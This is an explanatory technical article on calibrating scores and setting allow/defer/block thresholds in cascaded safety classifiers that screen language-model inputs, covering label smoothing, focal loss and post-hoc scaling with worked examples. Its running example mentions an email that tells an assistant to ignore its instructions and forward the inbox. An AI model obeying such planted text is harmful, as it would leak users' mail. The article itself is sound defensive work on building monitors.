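# Confidence calibration and deferral thresholds in cascaded safety classifiers

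## What a safety cascade decides and what its scores mean

A cascaded safety classifier is a chain of filters that screens a language model's inputs for harmful material. The first stage is a classifier that scores every input. It allows inputs that look clearly harmless, blocks those that look clearly harmful, and defers the rest to a slower and more expensive second stage, which may be a sanitiser that removes the suspect text, a larger model, or a human reviewer. The usual targets are prompt injections (instructions planted in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page), jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and requests for prohibited content.

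The first stage scores each input, and inputs that score between two thresholds go to the second stage. The scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that about 20% of the inputs scoring 0.2 are harmful. Setting the thresholds further apart always adds review work. Whether it also stops more attacks depends on where the first stage's mistakes fall on the score scale.

Both parts of the design are older than language models. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) trace the option to abstain to Chow's 1970 rule, which balances errors against abstentions, and the theory of that trade-off to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. The cascade comes from computer vision. In 2001, Viola and Jones built an object detector whose fast early layers rejected most of an image, so the slower layers ran only on the rest.

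### Allow, defer or block

A filter in front of a company's email assistant might receive 100,000 inputs a day, of which 1,000 (1%) are prompt injections. In one email, a customer asks when a parcel will arrive. A second ends with a line telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and forward the inbox to an outside address. In a third, a security trainer quotes an injection and asks colleagues to explain how it works. This email is harmless but uses many words common in attacks.

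For each email the classifier computes a logit z, a number that can take any value, positive or negative. The sigmoid function turns it into an attack probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the same relation read backwards gives z = log(p/(1−p)), the log-odds of p. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and each further unit multiplies the odds of an attack by about 2.7. Suppose the parcel question gets a logit of −4.6, the forwarding instruction 3.5 and the trainer's email −0.4. Their attack probabilities are then 0.01, 0.97 and 0.40.

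With a lower threshold of 0.2 and an upper threshold of 0.8, the filter allows the parcel question, blocks the forwarding instruction and defers the trainer's email. The scores between the thresholds form the uncertain band. An engineer can write the band in probabilities or in logits (here −1.39 to 1.39) and get the same decisions, because the sigmoid is strictly increasing and preserves the order of the scores.

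Published systems set the band differently. GuardChain, a pipeline described by Majhi, Gupta and colleagues in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), allows anything scoring below 0.35 and blocks anything above 0.65. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) also uses a band symmetrical about 0.5, from τ to 1−τ. The band need not be symmetrical, however. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of detectors for cyber misuse, starts with a symmetrical band around the decision threshold, then lets the two edges move separately because a symmetrical band ignores any difference in how serious the two kinds of error are. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, uses no upper threshold in the first stage, which sends everything it flags to a stronger classifier and refuses nothing by itself. A false alarm at the first stage uses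 some extra computation but doesn't itself cause a refusal, so many false alarms are tolerable there. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. A later version of the whole cascade flagged only 0.05% of production traffic.

For the email filter, suppose that an ordinary day comes out like this:

| First-stage decision | Attacks | Benign inputs | All inputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
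| Allow (below 0.2) | 100 | 98,450 | 98,550 |
| Defer (0.2 to 0.8) | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Block (above 0.8) | 600 | 50 | 650 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The deferral rate is 0.8%, so the first stage's coverage, the share of inputs it decides itself, is 99.2%. Its selective risk, the error rate on those inputs, is 150 out of 99,200, or 0.15%. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) describes the usual way to judge such systems, which is to plot selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

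The filter's selective risk is only 0.15%, but it allows 100 of the 1,000 attacks, a false-negative rate of 10%, before counting any that the second stage lets through. Its false-positive rate, the share of benign inputs that it blocks, is 50 out of 99,000, or about 0.05%. Selective risk pools the two kinds of error, and because there are 99 benign inputs for every attack, it mostly reflects how the filter handles benign inputs. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompt-injection filters at eBay, calls the standard measure insufficient for security because the two errors differ in how much harm they do and the reviewer who receives the deferred cases also makes mistakes.

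### Calibration and discrimination on ten inputs

A classifier can fail at calibration, by giving scores with the wrong numerical values, or separately at discrimination, by scoring benign inputs above harmful ones. The table below gives two sets of scores for five harmful and five benign inputs. The "ordered" scores put every harmful input above every benign one. The "calibrated" scores take only two values, 0.6 and 0.4, and match the frequencies exactly, because three of the five inputs at 0.6 are harmful and two of the five at 0.4 are. The last column gives the ordered scores with every logit divided by two.

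| Input | Truth | Ordered scores | Calibrated scores | Ordered scores, logits halved |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | harmful | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | harmful | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 3 | harmful | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | harmful | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 5 | harmful | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 6 | benign | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 7 | benign | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 8 | benign | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
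| 9 | benign | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 10 | benign | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The ordered scores have an AUROC of 1.0, and the calibrated ones have 0.6.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely the scores match the observed share of harmful inputs. To compute it, one groups the inputs into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share that is harmful, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of inputs. With bins 0.1 wide, inputs 4 and 5 share a bin. Their average score is 0.325 and both are harmful, so the gap is 0.675, with a weight of two tenths. Across all bins, the ordered scores have an ECE of 0.28 and the calibrated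 scores have an ECE of zero. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses a slightly different form, which compares the model's confidence in its predicted class with its accuracy. The form based on attack probability is more direct for a filter that acts at both ends of the scale.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the truth, counting harmful as 1 and benign as 0. Here the verdict turns round: 0.148 for the ordered scores against 0.240 for the calibrated ones, and lower is better. The reason is that the Brier score contains both properties. As Rafe and Das note, a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 separates them:

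Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

Resolution measures how much the share of harmful inputs varies between scores. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the mix of inputs and is 0.25 when half are harmful. If each distinct score is treated as its own group, the Brier score is 0.148 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.148 for the ordered scores and 0 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.24 for the calibrated scores. The calibrated scores have no miscalibration but give almost no information about which inputs are harmful. A classifier that gave all ten inputs 0.5 would do almost as well, with a Brier score of 0.25 and the same ECE of zero.

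If a single threshold of 0.5 decides every input, the ordered scores miss three of the five attacks (a 60% false-negative rate) and block no benign inputs. The calibrated scores miss 40% of the attacks and block 40% of the benign inputs. The calibrated scores catch more attacks at this threshold, but lowering it to 0.2 eliminates all errors for the ordered scores. No threshold can do this for the calibrated scores, because harmful and benign inputs share the same values.

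The two sets differ further once some inputs are deferred to review. In the ordered set, a band from 0.2 to 0.8 sends inputs 2 to 5 to review. The remaining six are all classified correctly, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is zero. In the calibrated set, the same band sends all ten inputs to review. If the band is narrowed to the five inputs scored 0.4, the filter blocks the other five, two of which are benign. The error rate on those five is 40%, the same as without review. The second stage may still correct mistakes among the inputs it receives, but it would do equally well with five inputs drawn at random.

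A low calibration error is even easier to achieve at the email filter's attack rate. A classifier that gave every email a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.0099, but would catch no attacks. The low attack rate also limits deferral. Calibrated scores must average 0.01 over the day, so at most 5,000 of the 100,000 inputs can score 0.2 or more. A calibrated filter would have to lower its bottom threshold to 0.1 or less to send 10% of its traffic to review. If the share above 0.2 stays well over 5%, either the scores are too high or attacks have become more common.

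Guard models tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that several widely used guards, including Llama Guard, gave most of their predictions a confidence between 90% and 100%, and that the best tested model at classifying prompts still had an average ECE of 14.4%. Newer guards can be better calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label, and 1.5% after a one-parameter adjustment.

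The same work compares it with a guard that reasons in text before giving its verdict. That guard gave 99.8% of inputs a score of zero or one, so an uncertain band strictly between those values can hold at most 0.2% of them. Such a guard may be accurate on average and still make a poor first stage. When its false-positive rate was capped at 1%, this one kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful inputs it catches).

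### Thresholds fixed by number or by rank

Halving the logits pulls every score towards 0.5 and changes no input's position in the order. With the thresholds still at 0.2 and 0.8, the band now holds inputs 1 to 7, where before it held inputs 2 to 5. The deferral rate has gone from 40% to 70%, and the classifier has learned nothing about any of these inputs. (Its ECE has in fact risen, from 0.28 to 0.34.)

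Suppose instead that the thresholds move with the scores. Halving the logits of 0.2 and 0.8 gives probabilities of one third and two thirds. Inputs 2 to 5 still fall between the thresholds, so the filter defers them, blocks input 1 and allows the five benign inputs, as it did with the original scores. The same holds for any strictly increasing function f, because a score lies between two thresholds exactly when f of the score lies between f of the thresholds. So an order-preserving change of scores alters what the filter defers if the thresholds stay at fixed numbers, but not if an engineer resets them to the same ranks.

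Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make this argument for abstaining classifiers in general. In their experiments with image classifiers, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, consistently lowered ECE but left the gap to an ideal ordering of the inputs largely unchanged. They also note that calibration can sometimes affect the ordering. A method that gives a whole range of scores a single value loses the order within that range, and temperature scaling can change which inputs count as most confident if there are more than two classes. An attack filter has only two, so temperature scaling cannot change its ordering.

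Some filters defer the inputs nearest to 0.5, up to a fixed share of traffic. Adding a constant to every logit preserves the order of the attack probabilities but changes which of them are nearest to 0.5, so these filters will then defer different inputs. A filter that defers the inputs between two thresholds will still defer the same ones if each threshold is moved to keep its rank among the scores.

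Lan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to Prompt Guard 2, a prompt-injection classifier with 86 million parameters, and tested it on 47,611 inputs. Scaling reduced its ECE from 0.821 to 0.571 and its Brier score from 0.817 to 0.439, but its AUROC stayed at 0.757, and with a single threshold at 0.5 it missed the same 39,119 attacks. Both before and after scaling, the cascade had to defer the same 91.89% of inputs, starting with the most uncertain, to bring its false-negative rate down to 1%. Attacks made up 88.2% of the test set, so the calibration figures would look quite different on traffic like the email filter's, but scaling would still leave the order of the scores unchanged.

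Calibration lets scores be read as probabilities. A lower threshold of 0.2 lets an input through when the chance of an attack is below one in five, but only if the scores are calibrated. An engineer can then weigh that policy against the harm from errors and the work of review. Thresholds set by rank make the workload predictable instead, because they send reviewers a chosen share of a reference day's traffic, whatever the scores mean. If a team recalibrates its filter but leaves the thresholds at 0.2 and 0.8, it changes both its policy and its workload, so a longer review queue the next morning is not evidence that the inputs have become harder. Label smoothing, which softens the targets during training, may change how inputs are ranked because it produces a different classifier.

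## Training the first stage: how label smoothing moves the scores

The first stage learns its scores from labelled examples. In ordinary training, a harmful example has a target of 1 and a benign example a target of 0, and training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −[t log s + (1−t) log(1−s)],

where t is the target and s is the score. With these hard targets, the loss on a harmful example keeps falling as its score approaches 1 and never reaches a minimum. A network large enough to memorise its training set can therefore go on pushing scores towards 0 and 1 long after its accuracy has stopped improving.

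Label smoothing softens the training targets so that the loss reaches its minimum at a finite score. With K classes, the correct class gets a target of 1 − ε + ε/K and each of the others gets ε/K, where ε is the smoothing strength. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton trace the method to an image classifier built by Szegedy and colleagues, and list later uses in speech recognition and translation (*When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, 2019). A common choice is ε = 0.1, which gives each wrong class a target of 0.0001 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A safety filter has two classes, so with the same ε the target for the harmful class is 0.95 on harmful examples and 0.05 on benign ones.

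### The range of smoothed scores

Consider a group of inputs that the classifier cannot tell apart, of which a share p is harmful. The harmful ones have a target of 1 − ε/2 and the benign ones a target of ε/2, so the average target is

p(1 − ε/2) + (1 − p)ε/2 = (1 − ε)p + ε/2.

For a single example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is s − t. Averaged over the group, it is zero when the score equals the average target. A perfectly fitted model trained on hard targets would score the group at p, and one trained with smoothing scores it at

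s = (1 − ε)p + ε/2.

At ε = 0.1, the smoothed score is 0.9p + 0.05, so scores lie between 0.05 and 0.95, and logits between −2.94 and 2.94. The table includes the three emails from the previous section: the parcel question (0.01), the trainer's email (0.40) and the forwarding instruction (0.97).

| Chance of an attack, p | Logit, hard targets | Score, ε = 0.1 | Logit, ε = 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
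| 0 | −∞ | 0.0500 | −2.94 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.0509 | −2.93 |
| 0.005 | −5.29 | 0.0545 | −2.85 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.0590 | −2.77 |
| 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.4100 | −0.36 |
| 0.97 | 3.48 | 0.9230 | 2.48 |
| 1 | ∞ | 0.9500 | 2.94 |

Label smoothing moves probabilities slightly towards the middle, but it nearly eliminates the differences between logits at each end of the scale. An input with a 1% chance of being an attack and one with a 0.1% chance are 2.31 logits apart with hard targets and 0.16 apart with smoothing.

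These limits describe a perfect fit. A real network can give a score below 0.05, but training on smoothed labels discourages such scores. If a benign training example scores 0.01, the next update raises its logit.

The squeeze also makes a well-fitted filter's scores less accurate as probabilities. On the email filter's traffic, where 1% of inputs are attacks, the smoothed scores average 0.059, nearly six times the true rate, and the ECE is at least 0.049. Smoothing could improve calibration on this traffic only if a model trained on hard targets were overconfident by more than 0.049.

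### What happens to a fixed band

Solving the formula for p gives p = (s − ε/2)/(1 − ε), which shows which inputs fall inside a band set in smoothed scores. At ε = 0.1, GuardChain's band of 0.35 to 0.65 hardly changes, so GuardChain now defers inputs whose chance of being an attack is between 0.333 and 0.667. The email filter's band of 0.2 to 0.8 becomes 0.167 to 0.833, and its decisions on the three example emails stay the same.

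Label smoothing can, however, make a very low threshold unusable. Suppose missed attacks are so harmful that the filter may allow only inputs scoring below 0.005. With smoothing at 0.1, a well-fitted model scores nothing below 0.05, so the filter must defer or block every input, even the benign ones. The email filter's review queue would grow from 800 inputs a day to more than 99,000. Only a smoothing strength below 0.01 leaves any scores under that threshold.

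The engineer can instead convert the threshold to the smoothed scale. A chance of 0.005 corresponds to a smoothed score of 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.05 = 0.0545, and with that threshold a perfectly fitted model makes the same decisions as before. But every input the filter may allow now has to score between 0.05 and 0.0545, a range 0.09 wide in logits. With hard targets, that range had no lower limit in logits.

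Smoothing makes the filter's decisions more sensitive to small errors of fit. Suppose an input has a one in 1,000 chance of being an attack, and the network's logit for it is 0.1 too high. With hard targets, the error moves the score from 0.001 to 0.0011, and the filter still allows the input. With smoothing, the same error moves the score from 0.0509 to 0.0560, which corresponds to a 0.0066 chance of an attack. This score is over the threshold, so the filter defers the input.

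### More errors among the confident decisions

Since s rises with p, smoothing doesn't change how a perfectly fitted model ranks inputs. Real networks fit some inputs better than others, so smoothing can make their rankings worse.

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks. For ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer and evaluated both on 40,000 photographs. For Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, they trained a network to label every pixel. They changed only the smoothing strength between runs, then plotted selective risk against coverage.

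Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the models had to answer everything. As coverage fell, the smoothed models soon did worse than those trained on hard targets, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. With the error rate on accepted ImageNet predictions limited to 1%, every smoothed model had coverage close to zero. In one street scene, the models with and without smoothing both mistook a stretch of pavement for road, but the smoothed model was far more confident.

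They also mixed the 40,000 photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had not seen in training. The table shows the most confident 10% of ResNet-50's predictions on the mixed set.

| Smoothing strength | Photographs accepted | Errors | Sketches accepted | Errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 7,940 | 94 (1.2%) | 1,148 | 74 (6.4%) |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 (2.3%) | 1,666 | 296 (17.8%) |
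| 0.2 | 6,808 | 225 (3.3%) | 2,280 | 549 (24.1%) |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 (3.8%) | 2,362 | 647 (27.4%) |

Label smoothing at the usual strength of 0.1 almost doubled confident errors on photographs and quadrupled them on sketches. The increase was smaller for the vision transformer, whose confident errors rose from 90 to 158 on photographs and from 35 to 102 on sketches. The sketch results are more worrying for a safety filter, because attackers keep producing inputs that look unlike the training data.

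Xia and colleagues explain the effect by comparing the two gradients. Relative to ordinary training, smoothing changes the gradient on the largest logit by

ε(1 − P_error) − ε/K,

where P_error is the chance that the prediction is wrong. A larger gradient means a stronger downward push, so smoothing holds down the top logit most when the prediction is likely to be right. If two predictions start out equally confident, the correct one loses more confidence than the wrong one, and the wrong one ends up ranked as safer.

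Suppose a filter with a single logit scores both a benign and a harmful training example at 0.01, confidently missing the harmful one. With hard targets, the update pulls the benign example's logit down with a strength of 0.01 and the harmful one's up with a strength of 0.99. With smoothing at 0.1, it pulls both logits up, the benign one with a strength of 0.04 and the harmful one with 0.94. Smoothing therefore moves the benign example towards the uncertain band and slightly weakens the correction of the missed attack.

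This argument is about training examples, but Xia and colleagues measured the harm on unseen ones. They infer that the effect carries over, with some support from their ImageNet results. Among unseen predictions with the same probability, the smoothed ResNet-50 had higher top logits when it was wrong than when it was right, while the model trained on hard targets showed little difference. This comparison isn't possible for a classifier with a single logit, because its probability determines the logit.

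### Text and tabular data with two classes

Xia and colleagues report the experiments closest to a safety filter in their appendices. They trained two recurrent networks to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, one with label smoothing and one without. The smoothed network made fewer errors overall but had a worse risk–coverage curve and more errors among its most confident predictions. They also trained small networks on two tables of customer data, one from a bank's telephone marketing and one from online shopping. Accuracy was very similar with and without smoothing, but the risk–coverage curves were again worse with it, and the networks trained without it came much closer to zero risk.

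All three comparisons agree with the image experiments, but they give little indication of how much label smoothing would harm a prompt-injection filter. The smoothing strength was 0.6, which gives targets of 0.7 and 0.3. If scores from 0.2 to 0.8 trigger deferral, a well-fitted filter with those targets would defer every input. The effect was weaker on the tabular data than on images, and Xia and colleagues warn that the networks made so few errors that the curves could look different in another training run. The curves also don't show how many of the extra errors were misses.

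### Logit normalisation fails with two classes

For models with many classes there is a remedy that needs no retraining. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, subtract the average logit m from each logit v_k, divide by the overall size of the result, and use the largest value as the confidence:

confidence = max(v_k − m) / (Σ|v_k − m|^r)^(1/r),

with the exponent r chosen on held-out data. They tested this and other adjustments on 84 ImageNet classifiers. One of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not reach a 2% error rate at any coverage with its original confidence scores. After the adjustment it reached that rate at 55.3% coverage.

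Xia and colleagues found that normalisation brought their smoothed image models close to those trained on hard targets, and hardly changed the hard-target models. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but lowers the normalised confidence when the logits are positive. Normalisation therefore lowers the confidence of predictions with a high top logit, which in smoothed models are more often wrong.

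With two classes, centring turns the logits into v and −v. The largest is |v|, the denominator is (2|v|^r)^(1/r), and the confidence is

|v| / (2^(1/r)|v|) = 2^(−1/r).

This doesn't depend on v. With r = 2, an obvious attack, an ordinary parcel question and a near coin-toss all get a confidence of 0.71, so the filter has no basis for deferring one rather than another. (If v is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined.)

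Without centring, the values are different, but only for a classifier with two separate outputs. The logit pairs (3, 1) and (5, 3) both give a probability of 0.88, but their normalised confidences at r = 2 are 0.95 and 0.86. This difference comes entirely from the constant added to both logits, which would help only if it happened to be higher for errors. A filter with a single output has no such constant, and dividing its logit by its absolute value gives 1 or −1.

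The appendices do not deal with this case. The experiments on film reviews and customer data compare smoothing with hard targets but include no normalised results. A separate discussion recommends centring the logits so that the largest are positive, though this made almost no difference on ImageNet, where the average logit was already close to zero. Normalisation could in principle still help a guard that sorts inputs into several kinds of harm, because it has more logits. An ordinary allow-or-block classifier must either recover from smoothing another way or be trained without it.

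### Calibration and noisy labels

The main argument for smoothing is that it reduces overconfidence. Müller and colleagues compared the ECE of three models trained with hard targets, the same models after temperature scaling, and models trained with smoothing.

| Task | Hard targets | After temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 (ε = 0.05) |
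| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 (ε = 0.1) |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 (ε = 0.1) |

Smoothing removed half or more of the calibration error in each case. Temperature scaling did slightly better on all three tasks, without retraining. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) applied label smoothing at a strength of 0.1 while fine-tuning large language models on three instruction datasets. Smoothing consistently lowered ECE and preserved accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

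The benefit depends on how overconfident the model would be without smoothing. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small pre-trained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With hard targets, its ECE was only 0.036. Smoothing at 0.1 gave 0.049, a difference within the variation between training runs, but smoothing at 0.5 raised the ECE to 0.201. Many guard models are much more overconfident than this, so moderate smoothing could well lower their ECE, but it could also make the lowest scores less useful for deciding what to allow.

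Müller and colleagues also found a drawback unrelated to thresholds. In a smoothed network, the internal representations of training examples from one class cluster tightly, and information about how each example resembles the other classes is lost. This hurts distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. On handwritten digits, smoothing lowered the larger network's error rate from 0.67% to 0.59% but raised that of the small network trained on its outputs from 0.74% to 0.91%. A cascade has the same problem if its first stage learns from a larger guard trained with smoothing. With two classes, the information lost is how much a benign input looks like an attack, and the uncertain band depends on it. But the loss is partial, since the clusters spread out again on unseen CIFAR-100 images and covered the full range of confidence.

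Smoothing may be more useful when some training labels are wrong. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) tested smoothing strengths from 0 to 0.2 on a language model that learned sentence difficulty from noisy labels. A strength of 0.1 worked best. Without smoothing, the model was overconfident, and at 0.15 or more its predictions got worse.

Wrong labels also soften the targets, even without smoothing. If annotators flip a random share ρ of the labels, the average target for a group of similar inputs becomes (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ. This is the smoothing formula with ε = 2ρ, so 5% of random label errors raise a well-fitted model's lowest score to 0.05. Adding smoothing at 0.1 raises it to 0.095. Smoothing can discourage a network from memorising individual wrong labels, but it can't correct the average target. A filter that needs to act on scores as low as 0.005 needs training data in which fewer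 than 0.5% of clearly benign inputs are labelled harmful.

### Softening each target separately

Label smoothing gives a plain question about a parcel the same target as a trainer's benign email that quotes an injection. If several people label each input, the target can instead be the share who call it harmful. For example, if four of ten annotators call the email harmful and none say this of the parcel question, the targets are 0.4 and 0. Clear inputs can then score near 0 or 1.

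Kohli compared the two methods on 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 annotations each and measured how well the model's uncertainty on a pair matched the disagreement among annotators. The correlation was 0.487 with hard targets, between 0.446 and 0.489 across five strengths of smoothing, and 0.643 with annotator shares as targets. Smoothing at 0.5 matched the annotators slightly better than training on annotator shares did on the most contested third of the pairs, but its mismatch on the clearest third was more than twice as large.

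A Brier score measured against the annotators' shares can be split into miscalibration and resolution. Smoothing at 0.3 cut miscalibration from 0.033 to 0.012 but barely changed resolution, which went from 0.160 to 0.161. Training on the annotators' shares gave a miscalibration of 0.005 and a resolution of 0.171. So smoothing corrected the scores on average but didn't help the model tell contested pairs from clear ones, and a deferral band depends on that distinction.

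In an exploratory test on conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe, Kohli found that even a few annotators help. The correlation was 0.440 with hard targets, 0.645 with three annotators per conversation, 0.715 with ten and 0.771 with all 58.

Plain smoothing did better in a two-class study of medical images. Wei, Torresani and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Histopathology Image Classifiers using Label Smoothing*, trained networks to distinguish two kinds of bowel polyp, using labels from seven pathologists. Plain smoothing reduced ECE from 8.9% to 3.2% and raised AUROC from 84.7% to 85.6%. The best method based on agreement between the pathologists reached an ECE of 2.8% and an AUROC of 86.3%, so plain smoothing achieved most of the reduction in ECE.

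The rise in AUROC is weaker evidence than it looks. For each method, Wei and colleagues reported the setting with the lowest ECE among those that beat the hard-target model on AUROC, which guaranteed an improvement. AUROC also averages over the whole ranking, so a smoothed model could improve in the middle of the scale and still place more errors at the bottom, where a filter allows inputs without review.

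Developers of safety classifiers have begun to use targets of this kind without paying many annotators. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting jailbreaks during a conversation, uses the share of three existing classifiers that flag a reply, so the target can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. *ProbGuard* (2026), which estimates the risk of a reply from its first few words, builds each target from 16 continuations sampled from the language model. In malware detection, *DeepTrust* (2025) mixes each hard label with the probability from a simpler classifier. Targets built from other classifiers repeat those classifiers' mistakes, so if all three of *SafeDream*'s classifiers miss a harmful reply, the reply's target is 0.

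### Focal loss and the missing test on guard models

Focal loss also discourages extreme scores. It multiplies the ordinary loss on an example by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Examples the model already classifies well therefore count for less. Unlike smoothing, focal loss keeps the targets at 0 and 1, so a perfectly fitted model's scores can still reach those values.

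Focal loss also moves the scores, and in the middle of the scale it moves them further than label smoothing at 0.1 does. With γ = 2, a common setting, an input with a 0.5% chance of being an attack gets a score of about 0.12. The lower threshold therefore moves from 0.005 to about 0.12, and the inputs that the filter may allow can score anywhere from 0 to that threshold. GuardChain's band from 0.35 to 0.65 would cover every input with a chance of being an attack between 0.16 and 0.84.

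Researchers have used focal loss in guard models mainly to handle the rarity of attacks in training data. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) fine-tuned five classifiers, including Prompt Guard 2 and a DeBERTa-based injection detector, on data in which only 3.6% of examples were harmful. It compared six training strategies for handling this imbalance, including focal loss but not label smoothing.

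There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of uniform label smoothing on a guard model, even in work on deferral. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) treats guards as routers that block, pass or defer, and compares its own calibration method with temperature scaling and two other adjustments, but not with smoothing.

Their method limits confidence case by case. They took 1,000 safety cases and rewrote each as a prompt, a reply, a conversation and logs of AI agents at work. For each version of a case, they average the probability that the guard gives to the correct label on the other versions. Training penalizes the guard if its confidence on that version is higher than this average, and by default penalizes it less for being too cautious. On three benchmarks in unfamiliar formats, the trained guard's ECE was 35 percentage points lower than the original model's. Its F1 score,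 which combines precision and recall, rose by 45 points, so much of the improvement in ECE probably came from making fewer mistakes. The penalty treats a confident miss and a confident false alarm alike.

The effect of smoothing itself would be easy to test. A team could train the same guard with and without it, set each version's two thresholds so that both versions block and defer the same shares of a held-out sample, and count the attacks that score below each version's lower threshold.

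## Calibrating the scores after training

A team can also correct a classifier's scores without retraining it. This method, called post-hoc calibration, adds a function that turns each raw score into a better estimate of the probability of an attack.

The team first sets aside labelled inputs that were not used in training and splits them in two. It fits the function on one half, usually by minimising the same cross-entropy loss as in training. It then freezes the function and measures the calibration error on the other half. In *Safety-Flag*, a test of language models as content moderators, Hu (2026) repeated these steps over 20 random splits to see how much the result depended on the split. The team sets the thresholds last, because a new function changes what a score of 0.2 means.

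The inputs used for calibration have to be ones the network wasn't trained on, because a large network fits its training examples too well and its scores on them look more reliable than they are. The inputs should also resemble the traffic the classifier will receive. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the later inputs come from the same distribution, which is hard to guarantee for a filter that people are trying to get past.

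### Temperature, Platt and isotonic scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one fitted number T:

q = σ(z/T),

where σ is the sigmoid function and q the corrected score. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the method to a test of calibration that Cox published in 1958. They also prove that the loss has a single minimum, so a simple search finds the best T, as long as the classifier gets at least one held-out input wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the "calibrated" scores all end up at 0 or 1. This can easily happen by chance. A filter that errs on 0.2% of inputs has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on a random 500. One remedy is to require that T be at least 1, so that calibration can never make the scores more extreme.

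Platt scaling, from 1999, adds an intercept:

q = σ(az + b).

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. The intercept b can correct scores that are all too high or all too low. If every held-out attack outscores every benign input, the best slope is infinite. Platt avoided this by softening the targets to (N+1)/(N+2) for N attacks and 1/(M+2) for M benign inputs. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) describes this as a kind of label smoothing. With 1,000 of each, the smoothing is very mild, giving targets of 0.999 and 0.001, whereas label smoothing at 0.1 would give 0.95 and 0.05.

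Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower chance of an attack. It finds the non-decreasing function f that minimises the squared error Σ(f(zᵢ) − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign input. The algorithm sorts the held-out inputs by score and starts with each input's label as its value. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and gives both the average of their labels. It repeats this until no value falls, which makes f a step function.

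The table shows the results of Platt and isotonic scaling on the ten inputs with "ordered" scores from the first section. Ten inputs are far too few for a real fit, but they illustrate how the two methods differ.

| Input | Truth | Raw score | Platt (a = 0.96, b = 1.36) | Isotonic |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | harmful | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 2 | harmful | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 3 | harmful | 0.40 | 0.73 | 1 |
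| 4 | harmful | 0.35 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 5 | harmful | 0.30 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | benign | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 7 | benign | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 8 | benign | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 9 | benign | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10 | benign | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |

Temperature scaling has no column because it has almost no effect here. The best T is 1.02, and no score moves by as much as 0.01. The scores are too low rather than too extreme, and dividing the logits by T can't raise them all. Platt scaling raises them, so a threshold of 0.5 now separates the two classes. Isotonic regression overfits the ten inputs, whose scores happen to separate perfectly by class, and gives each one a score of 0 or 1. With a deferral band from 0.2 to 0.8, the filter defers inputs 2 to 5 on the raw scores, inputs 3 to 7 after Platt scaling, and none after isotonic regression.

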